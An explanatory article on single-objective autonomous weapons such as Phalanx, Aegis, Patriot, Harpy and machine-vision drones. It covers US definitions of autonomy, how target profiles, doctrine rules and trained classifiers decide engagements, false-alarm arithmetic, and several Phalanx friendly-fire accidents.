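# Human control of single-objective autonomous military systems

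## Weapons built for one task, and the terms used for them

A single-objective autonomous military system is a weapon with one job, such as stopping incoming missiles or destroying radars, that can select and attack targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Navies have had such weapons since about 1980. These systems already raise the main difficulty with autonomous weapons, which is how people can keep control of a weapon that acts faster than they do or out of their sight. Much of the public debate, however, concerns machines that armies may build later.

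### One engagement, step by step

The simplest example is a gun on a warship. On 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that the ship used its Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that fires at whatever gets past the longer-range defences. US destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to officials cited in CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*.

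Phalanx follows a sequence common to most weapons of this kind. The radar detects an object. The computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement, and then classifies the object by checking whether its readings match those of a threat. Once the decision to fire is made, the gun fires. The target is then assessed to see whether it has been destroyed, and the gun stops or continues. An engagement is the attack on one target, from the decision to fire to the effect. Official lists divide the sequence differently. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a fact file on the gun, puts evaluation before tracking, while an older fact sheet, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists nine functions and ends with "cease fire".

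That last function matters because the gun can quickly run out of ammunition. By the Navy's figures, it fires 4,500 rounds a minute at a missile and its magazine holds 1,550, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire. If it kept shooting at wreckage, it would soon have no rounds left for the next missile.

*Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, describes two ways the crew can run the sequence. In manual mode the computer finds the threat and shows a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires. In automatic mode the computer program goes from search to kill assessment on its own, though the operator can use an override to break off the attack. It is unclear which mode the Gravely's crew had selected. The two modes differ in only one of the six steps, the decision. In automatic mode people make that decision beforehand and in general terms, when they write the program's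 criteria and turn the switch, and nobody makes it about the particular missile.

### What counts as autonomous

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons in the US military, bases its definitions on that same step. An autonomous weapon system can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator once a person has switched it on. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subtype designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do nearly everything else unaided, including finding and tracking targets, timing the shot and homing in.

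Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In manual mode it behaves as a semi-autonomous one.

A "specific target group" has to be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class of target or a model of tank. The definition of autonomous weapons depends on what a weapon can do, while the definition of semi-autonomous weapons depends on what people intend it to do. A weapon that could act alone, but that nobody means to use that way, seems to fit both.

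Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a "loop". *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, gives the usual meanings. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has decided to attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects its own targets while a person watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects its own targets and nobody can halt it. The directive never uses these words, but "in the loop" corresponds roughly to "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" to "operator-supervised". The American term "autonomous" covers weapons with people on the loop as well as out of it, so a reader can't tell from that word alone whether anyone can stop the weapon.

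No definition of autonomous weapons has international agreement. Scharre and Horowitz wrote as much in 2015, and in July 2026 Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still found that the term "has no settled meaning". This is partly because governments and campaigners are debating definitions and a ban at the same time, so any definition also affects which existing weapons a ban would cover. The American definitions may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. No new version seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

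### What "single-objective" means

"Single-objective" is a descriptive label with no legal definition. The weapons it describes are designed to achieve one defined result, such as keeping missiles from reaching a ship or disabling an enemy radar. Because a machine cannot directly sense "enemy missile", engineers give it a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings (speed, heading, radar signal, shape) that it will treat as a target. People also limit where and when the weapon may pursue the result. Some of these limits are orders or settings, and others come from the hardware, such as the range of a gun or the fuel in a drone. The Department of Defense requires designs that complete engagements within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator.

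A weapon with one objective can have several kinds of target. The Phalanx gun was built to stop anti-ship cruise missiles, and the version the Navy first installed in 1999 added a sensor for small fast boats, helicopters and drones. The gun still protects the ship at close range, but it can now engage a much wider range of targets.

The label also does not indicate how sophisticated a weapon is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that people use "autonomy" to refer to three separate things: the relation between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the task it performs. They compare a toaster with a mine. Both run on simple mechanical switches with no human in the loop after activation, but the mine is far more dangerous because of the task it performs.

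### The main families

Close-in guns such as Phalanx, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Kashtan are a ship's last defence against missiles. Area air defence systems launch interceptor missiles at aircraft and missiles farther away; the best known are the American ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot. Vehicle active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena, destroy incoming rockets and missiles before they hit a tank. All three types have modes in which people are on the loop.

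Two more families of weapons operate with no human on the loop. An anti-radar loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy, the standard example, flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. A torpedo-launching mine releases a torpedo when a ship passes, and the torpedo chases the ship. Scharre and Horowitz listed one such mine, the PMK-2, as in service with Russia and China.

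The newest family consists of drones that complete an attack alone. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator, even where jamming has cut the radio link. This claim is open to question because the description of the V2U as autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence, one side of the war, and CSIS is inconsistent on the point. CSIS writes that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

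Defensive systems are far more common than the other kinds. In February 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences, and Phalanx alone was in 25 navies. The count is rough because the underlying list includes states that were still developing a system, and it is now nearly twelve years old. These weapons protected bases and vehicles with people in them and fired at objects. The one possible exception was a South Korean sentry gun that targeted people, and published accounts disagreed on whether it could fire without a person's authorisation.

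### Hard cases

An armed landmine attacks whatever sets it off, and nobody can then stop the explosion. Whether that makes it an autonomous weapon depends on whether a pressure switch "selects" a target. The Department of Defense avoids the question by excluding mines from its directive. Scharre and Horowitz argue that mines can be treated separately because a mine is simple enough to be predictable and stays where someone put it, so a person controls where it explodes, though not who or what sets it off. That reasoning does not apply to the torpedo-launching mine, whose weapon moves, so they put it closer to the Harpy. The American exclusion, read literally, covers both kinds of mine.

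A homing missile fired at a chosen ship is semi-autonomous under the directive, even if the missile only switches on its seeker after launch and nobody can recall it. The seeker may recognise only a type of target, so control lies in how people use the missile. The crew picks the ship, then fires so that, as far as possible, only that ship will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Submarine crews used the German Wren torpedo in a similar way during the Second World War. They fired it only after finding a ship, and it ran straight for 400 metres before steering toward the noise of a propeller.

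Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that attack radars to show how much a weapon's classification depends on time and area. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours. A crew has to know of a particular radar before firing a HARM, or it will waste the missile, whereas a Harpy crew needs to know only of a region where radars might be. The HARM is therefore semi-autonomous and the Harpy autonomous, even though the Harpy's seeker need not be more sophisticated.

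Some critics reply that a homing missile also selects its target, since its seeker determines what it hits. Scharre and Horowitz answer that autonomous weapons would then have existed for some seventy years and the whole debate would be needless. This answer relies on their premise that autonomous weapons, however defined, mostly do not exist yet, so anyone who doubts the premise has less reason to accept it. There is still a practical difference, because a crew firing a homing missile knows which ship it is attacking, while a crew using an autonomous weapon does not. But this difference depends as much on how the weapon is used as on the weapon itself. If a crew fired the same homing missile into a busy strait with no particular ship in mind, it would be hard to call the attack semi-autonomous.

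A drone whose pilot has locked it onto a target is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. Pilots flew early versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, and the drone could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the data link. The category is harder to apply when the person chose a group. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks in the area, it may be attacking the group that the commander selected or any tank it finds. The directive does not specify how close together the tanks must stay to count as the selected group.

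Outside observers can have trouble establishing even basic facts about how a weapon was used. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, with no data connection between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's strike missions.

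The last case is a weapon able to act alone that policy keeps semi-autonomous. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", and according to Just Security the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Such a weapon fits the American definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because it can select targets itself but is meant to leave that decision to an operator. Just Security resolves the overlap by treating a weapon as autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select targets, which seems sensible. But under that reading, a military could move such a drone from one category to the other by changing its orders, with no outwardly visible change to the machine.

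### Software that recommends targets

Targeting software differs from all of these weapons. The Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026, combines intelligence and recommends targets. It has no single defined result and no munition of its own. A person has to accept the recommendation, choose a weapon and order the strike.

CSIS argues that software of this sort should count as a weapon system. The American definition depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, and software that assigns targets and determines when to strike would be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. This reading of the definition seems right, but it overstates what Maven does today. Maven does not engage anything, and CSIS itself expects only that software will "soon" do so without an operator.

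*Close-In Weapon System Radar* also covers the Ship Self-Defense System, which links the radars and weapons, including Phalanx, on American warships that lack Aegis. Depending on the setting, the same software either shows operators a "recommend engage" display or automatically fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile and launches decoys.

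## How the objective is built into the weapon

Software that recommends a target or fires at one must first check sensor readings against a target profile. Depending on the weapon, a radar measures an object's position and movement, a radio receiver picks up a signal, or a camera records light. The weapon serves its purpose only to the extent that the profile matches the threats people had in mind.

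### Phalanx: anything that could hit the ship

The Phalanx gun has two radars. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the search radar uses moving-target indication, which filters out echoes from stationary objects. For each remaining object, it gives the computer a bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude.

The computer then runs a few tests, all of which an object must pass to become a target. It discards any object moving away from the ship. If an object is approaching but not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its speed and heading whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It also discards objects below a minimum speed or above a maximum, and the crew can adjust both limits within fixed bounds.

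None of these tests checks who owns the object. Military aircraft usually carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but Phalanx does not use it. In effect, the gun's target profile is "something within a certain range of speeds that could hit this ship". Few harmless objects fit that description on the open sea during a missile attack. The profile works much less well near friendly aircraft, and in a 1996 exercise a Japanese Phalanx shot down the American plane towing its practice target.

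At about eight kilometres, the search radar hands the target over to the track radar, which covers a much smaller patch of sky far more precisely. The computer waits until a hit is likely, usually at about two kilometres, and then fires or recommends firing, depending on the mode. The radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it. This method, called closed-loop spotting, makes the gun very good at hitting any target that passed the earlier tests, but it cannot correct a wrong choice of target.

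### Aegis: rules that the crew switches on

Aegis defends a much larger area, and its radar can track more than 100 objects at once, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). One fixed set of tests would not suit every situation, so the crew can change the rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. *A Primer on Naval Theater Air Defense* (Maiorano, Carr and Bender, 1996) describes them as programmable "if-then" statements, each linking readings such as speed, altitude, range and IFF response to an automatic or semi-automatic action.

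Under one invented doctrine statement, the system automatically engages any track that is within 20 nautical miles, below 300 metres, faster than 500 knots and closing, and that gives no friendly IFF reply. Another statement might use the same readings at a longer range but only alert an operator. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat-system manuals, refers to people inserting doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". An officer can therefore make the ship much more or less ready to fire without altering the radar or the missiles.

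These rules apply to the track, the software's record of an object, which may be incorrect. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) lists the contents of a track as the object's position, movement, class, type and, where possible, whether it is friendly. The software builds this record by assigning each new radar measurement to a track. It can choose the wrong track when objects fly close together or turn unpredictably, or when there are too few radar updates. The rule may then work exactly as written and still produce the wrong result.

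Even a simple reading such as speed depends on design choices. Radar measurements are noisy, so the software smooths them. Heavy smoothing gives steady values that are good for long predictions but responds slowly when the target manoeuvres, while light smoothing follows a turn more closely but lets in more noise. According to Bath, most combat systems smooth the same measurements differently for different jobs.

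Doctrine also contains assumptions about the enemy. A ship's crew generally knows before meeting any target who is likely to attack and with what weapons. The identification rules use that context to set how much more evidence the system needs before it labels a track. Certainty normally grows as the object approaches and the radar collects more measurements, and it must reach a certain level before an engagement. A crew can usually get a better identification by waiting, but then has less time to act on it.

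### Patriot: sorting tracks into classes

The Army's Patriot system sorts tracks into classes such as aircraft, cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It relies heavily on flight profile to do this. A ballistic missile descends fast and steeply along a predictable arc, while an aircraft flies a flatter path and can turn. Identification friend or foe (IFF) then helps separate friendly aircraft from hostile ones. A valid reply to an IFF query is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken or switched off.

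A track's class determines which rules of engagement apply. In 2003 the rules permitted a Patriot crew to fire in self-defence at a British Tornado jet because the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, lists track classification among the known weaknesses that operators need to understand.

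Like Phalanx, Patriot either waits for an operator to authorise each engagement (semi-automatic mode) or fires unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, thought that logic suited Safeguard well because its designers expected it to be used in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept very high risks, and because there is little ordinary traffic at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and misclassification is more likely.

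When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of the engagement. The Army then used an objective and much of the logic from a setting where nearly everything on the radar was a threat in one where most things were not.

### Harpy: a library of radar signals

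An anti-radar weapon can recognize its target more easily because the target broadcasts. Radars differ in frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses, so a receiver can compare an incoming signal with stored descriptions. Accounts of the Israeli Harpy usually say it works this way, with a library of enemy radar signals and an assigned search area. *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure from the manufacturer, IAI, calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and advertises a seeker with wide radio-frequency coverage, but mentions neither a library nor a search area.

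Several Harpys can fly at once to cover an area without overlapping, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*. A Harpy cannot detect from a radar signal what is next to the antenna, so it could match the signal correctly and still make an unacceptable strike, for instance if the enemy had parked the radar beside a hospital.

American designers used the same arrangement. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, explains that the Pentagon restricted its autonomous weapons to attack only targets that matched a library of approved ones and to search only an assigned area for an authorised time. Work's example is CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979. Its sonar logic ignored surface ships and responded only to submarine sounds, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields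 were and stayed away.

### Drones that finish an attack after losing the link

Small attack drones in Ukraine need onboard guidance because jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot, often just before impact. Many now use machine vision to fly the last stretch. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026), citing the British outlet Forces News, puts this stretch at several hundred metres. The pilot flies toward the target and marks it on the video feed. The software stores the marked image, looks for the best match in each new frame and steers to keep it centred. If the link fails, the drone keeps flying toward the marked target.

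Following a marked target is a different task from recognising one. A tracker finds the patch of each new picture that most resembles the patch the pilot marked, which it can do without identifying the object. A recogniser assigns an object to a class, such as "armoured vehicle", and may do so before any person has noticed it. Many claims about "AI drones" are hard to interpret because the term covers both kinds of system.

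The best-documented failure is in following a target. Russia introduced machine vision on its Lancet-3 drone in 2023. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute also quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who in May 2025 called the technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. Drones lost moving targets, and the cameras on small first-person-view (FPV) drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres. The institute concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale.

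Use has grown since then. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed that Russia intercepted, in which a Ukrainian drone keeps tracking its target after losing the signal. The footage shows that the method works in combat, but a single video cannot show how often.

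Claims about recognition need more caution. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, June 2026) reported a Ukrainian ministry's account of drones that analyse live video in the last phase of a strike to identify military equipment. The ministry was describing its own weapons. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* says that developers used more than 10,000 videos of interceptions to tune the guidance of the P1-Sun Long, a Ukrainian drone that hunts Russia's Shahed attack drones. The interceptor detects the Shahed before its operator does, and the operator then clicks on the box around it. StrategyPage says this succeeds "nearly every time", but that is hard to judge without a count of launches and misses. Recognising a Shahed does look easier than most recognition tasks, since it has a distinctive shape and usually appears against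 open sky.

In both examples, a person still chooses the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. A Ukrainian National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the current state "task-level autonomy". Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make any decision to strike, according to the news report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*.

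Russia's V2U is the most likely exception. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found no components for an operator's link, but found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. This is stronger evidence than a statement by either government, because an operator cannot approve a strike without a link to the drone. It doesn't show how the drone chooses its target. The drone might search for any of several kinds of vehicle, or fly to a set location and attack the closest match. CSIS adds that Russia has kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

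### What changes when a classifier is trained

In the older weapons, engineers wrote the target profile, including limits such as the minimum speed. Anyone with access to the program can read those limits, ask why they were chosen and change them. After a bad engagement, investigators can compare the recorded readings with the profile and find the condition that let the target through.

A trained classifier, the program that assigns an image to a class, has no such list of conditions. Developers collect images and label them, for example as "tank" or "not tank". A training program then adjusts a very large number of values inside the classifier until its outputs mostly match the labels. The trained classifier gives each new image a score, such as 0.93 for "tank". The profile is whatever pattern separated the labelled examples, and it may include things the developers never noticed, such as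 the type of ground the tanks were standing on.

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue that such weapons need their own rules for this reason. They describe three problems: people cannot readily inspect why the model gave an answer, its performance can fall sharply in conditions missing from the training data, and it can get worse over time after deployment. In one of their scenarios, a model trained on vehicles in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They contrast these weapons with the Harpy, whose behaviour they regard as predictable.

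Hand-written rules are more predictable than trained classifiers, though the difference is easy to overstate. Engineers can work out from written rules what the weapon will do with a given set of readings, but the rules may still be wrong about what those readings mean. Hawley calls Patriot's hand-written algorithms "brittle" because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. With a trained classifier, engineers are much less able to work out the response in advance and have to rely on trials, which may not cover the conditions of the next battle.

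There is also a case for using trained classifiers. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and people made most of those errors. A classifier could save lives if it distinguished tanks from tractors more reliably than a tired soldier does. Training may also be the only practical option for some targets, since nobody has written reliable rules for recognising a partly hidden vehicle from its pixels.

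Training also complicates a common argument about control. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and set their parameters and restrictions. This describes a speed limit in Phalanx or a doctrine statement in Aegis well. With a trained classifier, people choose the examples and restrictions, but no one directly chooses the boundary between target and non-target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", since much of what an operator can oversee is settled before the weapon reaches the field.

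### The form these weapons share

For all their differences, most of these weapons apply a condition of the same form:

**Engage if s ≥ τ AND the area, time, direction and identification limits are all met.**

Here *s* is a score for how well the readings match the target profile, and *τ* (tau) is the threshold the score must reach. A trained classifier gives a graded score. Phalanx in effect gives 1 if an object passes all of the system's tests and 0 if it does not. Its thresholds are the speed and heading values in those tests. Some weapons do not use all of the limits.

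| Weapon | Target profile | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Approaching object, within a speed range, able to hit the ship | Range of the gun; mode set by the crew |
| Aegis | Track that fits an active doctrine statement | Range, altitude and IFF conditions in the statement |
| Patriot | Track classified as a type of missile or hostile aircraft | Defended area; IFF; operating mode; rules of engagement |
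| Harpy | Radar signal that matches a stored description | Search area; fuel |
| Drone with visual lock | Image that resembles the one the pilot marked | Distance left to fly; battery |

Much of the weapon's safety comes from joining its conditions with AND, so that it engages only when all of them are met. Adding a limit can only remove engagements, so a commander can tighten a limit without understanding the classifier. But limits remove correct engagements as well as mistaken ones. A limit is also only as reliable as the sensor that checks it. A drone whose satellite navigation has been jammed may be unable to determine whether it is still inside its permitted area. According to the ministry, Ukrainian drones with AI get around this by comparing roads and rivers in the camera's view with stored satellite images. An error in that comparison would shift the boundary of the search area as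 well as the drone's estimated position.

### Missed threats and false alarms

Harmless objects sometimes resemble threats, so no threshold separates the two perfectly. If engineers lower the threshold *τ*, the weapon detects more threats but also attacks more harmless objects. Raising it has the opposite effect. A better sensor or classifier can reduce both missed threats and false attacks at once.

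The right balance between missed threats and false shots depends on how much harm each does. Suppose the probability that a track is hostile is *p*, the harm from ignoring a real threat is *M*, and the harm from attacking something harmless is *F*. If a shot always stops the threat, the expected harm is *pM* from holding fire and (1 − *p*)*F* from firing. Firing therefore does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, if missing a real threat is ten times as bad as a false shot, and 50% if the two are equally bad.

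A ship's crew might accept the 9% figure when the likely false target is a drone or debris, but they should not accept it when the likely false target is an airliner. The computer can apply either figure, but it cannot work out *F* and *M*. A person has to set them, usually long before the engagement and often without writing them down as numbers. Missing a real threat can be deadly. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was in standby mode.

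The number of harmless objects around an autonomous weapon can matter more than its accuracy, though people tend to judge such weapons by accuracy. If a system detects 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones, and there are 1,000 harmless tracks for each hostile one, it will flag about five harmless tracks for every hostile track it detects.

- Hostile tracks flagged: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99
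- Harmless tracks flagged: 1,000 × 0.005 = 5

Although the system classifies more than 99% of all tracks correctly, only about one in six of the tracks it flags is a real threat (0.99 out of 5.99). If it fired automatically at everything it flagged, most of its targets would be harmless.

The same arithmetic affects the scores of a trained classifier. Suppose developers train one on equal numbers of tanks and harmless vehicles, and a score of 0.99 on that mixture means a 99% chance of a tank, or odds of 99 to 1. In a place with 1,000 harmless vehicles for every tank, the classifier would still give the same image a score of 0.99, but the odds would be 99 to 1,000, or about a 9% chance of a tank.

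Several layers of defence make missed threats less likely. Bath gives a simplified formula for the chance of destroying every missile in a raid:

**P = [1 − (1 − k)^L]^N**

Here *k* is the chance that one layer destroys one missile, *L* is the number of layers and *N* is the number of missiles. A single layer with a 70% chance of destroying each missile stops an entire five-missile raid only 17% of the time. Three such layers stop it 87% of the time. Designers could therefore set a stricter threshold in each layer and still have a strong defence.

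Layers also give harmless objects more chances to be mistaken for threats. If a harmless aircraft passed through three independent layers, each with a 0.5% false-alarm rate, its risk of attack would be about 1.5%. Both calculations rely on the strong assumption that the layers err independently. If all three use the same faulty track, they will probably make the same mistake, and the extra layers will add little protection for the ship or the aircraft.

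### How limits on area and time change the ratio

Limits reduce false engagements by reducing the number of harmless objects the weapon classifies. In the example with 1,000 harmless tracks, suppose the crew knows the attack must come from a sector containing a tenth of them. If the weapon may engage only in that sector, it classifies 100 harmless tracks and wrongly flags 0.5 of them on average, so there are about two correct engagements for every false one. If the crew also knows when the attack will come, and activates the weapon for only a tenth of the period, ten harmless tracks remain.

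| Limits in force | Harmless tracks judged | False targets per attack | True targets per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Area | 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Area and time | 10 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

With both limits, the weapon engages about 20 real threats for each harmless object. Without them, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.005% to get the same ratio, which is usually much harder than limiting the weapon to a smaller area.

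This gain depends on knowledge of the enemy. If hostile and harmless objects were spread evenly across the region, halving the area would halve the number of each. There would be fewer false attacks in total, but each engagement would be just as likely to be a mistake. If the crew chooses the wrong sector or hour, the limit prevents the weapon from engaging the attacker.

Delay can make a limit on a weapon's search area ineffective. The American Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The radius of that area grows with time, so the area grows with the square of time. A ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere within about 177 square nautical miles after 15 minutes, and within about 707 after half an hour. If shipping is evenly spread, the missile would encounter four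 times as many other vessels after half an hour as after 15 minutes, although it still has only one intended target.

Two American weapons designed to attack ground vehicles search areas of very different sizes. Each submunition of the Army's Sense and Destroy Armor shell scanned a circle roughly 150 metres across, according to Deveraux, and the Army used the shell in Iraq in 2003. LOCAAS, a small flying munition designed to hunt missile launchers, could search 62 square miles, according to Work. That is about 9,000 times the area. With one harmless vehicle per square kilometre and the same invented 0.5% false-alarm rate, a full LOCAAS search would produce about 0.8 false targets on average. A single scan by the artillery submunition would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of producing one.

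The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS. Work says its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially for larger search areas or longer missions. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to jam.

Longer missions carry another risk because a loitering weapon may judge the same object many times. If each look had an independent 0.5% chance of a false match, a harmless object would have about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once in 60 looks. Designers can counter this by requiring several matches in a row. This works well against random sensor noise but does little to protect a civilian truck that looks like a missile launcher from every angle, since each look repeats the same error.

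## When the weapon meets its objective and defeats the intention

If a weapon destroys a civilian truck because the truck matches its target profile for a missile launcher, it has worked as designed. The sensor readings were good, and the munition hit what it was aimed at. The mistake is that the profile also fits objects the commander did not want to attack, and better aim would not correct that.

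### What the commander wants and what the profile measures

A captain who switches on a close-in gun wants to keep the crew alive without hurting anyone on nearby ships or aircraft. The gun's target profile is only a substitute for those aims, though it usually works in the situations the engineers expected. It can fail even when the gun destroys its target. In 1983 a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Antrim destroyed a practice drone at close range, but debris bounced off the sea, struck the ship and killed a civilian instructor on board.

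Something can match the weapon's target profile even though the commander does not want it attacked. This can happen in three ways. In a wrong match, something the commander never meant to attack produces readings that fit the profile. In a stale activation, the profile and the decision to switch the weapon on were both reasonable, but the situation has since changed. For example, if a commander sends a Harpy to hunt for radars and a ceasefire begins an hour later, the radars still match and the weapon still attacks them. In deception, an enemy deliberately produces matching readings.

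These three problems require different repairs, though real accidents often combine them. Engineers can fix some wrong matches by improving the profile, but even with a perfect profile, the Harpy would have had no way to detect the ceasefire. Handling that case requires a shorter mission or a way to recall the weapon. Countering deception requires readings that are hard to fake.

### Three Phalanx accidents

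On 11 October 1989, the cargo ship USS El Paso and the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima were on a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from El Paso's Phalanx gun struck Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor, according to *From a contemporary news report* (1989). The usual account is that the gun hit its target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. The news report mentions no drone, so that account is less certain than the death.

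If the usual account is right, the gun followed its rule. A falling wreck can still be fast, close and moving toward the ship. The rule included no test for whether the wreck could still do damage or for what lay behind it. The second omission mattered more, because a gun that follows a falling object points lower and lower until it is firing along the surface, where the other ships are. Phalanx rounds can travel about 5.5 kilometres, more than three times the range at which they are effective against a missile.

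The next accident happened in combat, off Kuwait on 25 February 1991. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, and the gun fired a quick burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship, according to a Pentagon account, GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through thin metal and a guest berth, but there were no casualties.

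Accounts differ on why the chaff was in the air. The Pentagon says the gun fired during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst during a false alarm that afternoon, after the British destroyer HMS Exeter mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch and warned the other ships. Video from inside Missouri shows two separate alerts, which fits TWZ's chronology but doesn't prove when the gun fired. If TWZ is right, the gun shot at a decoy launched because of a mistaken warning, when no missile was coming.

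The Pentagon's investigators wrote that the gun "malfunctioned", but they identified no fault. Phalanx could not identify the chaff as an ally's, but the chaff should probably still have failed one of the gun's tests. A chaff cloud soon slows to about the speed of the wind, which ought to be below the minimum speed for a target. Perhaps the crew had set that limit very low, the radar picked up the chaff while it was still moving fast, or something in the gun broke. This uncertainty makes the Jarrett case weaker evidence of a machine correctly following its rule. It is clearer that the rule had no condition to exclude an ally's decoys or to keep the gun from firing toward Missouri.

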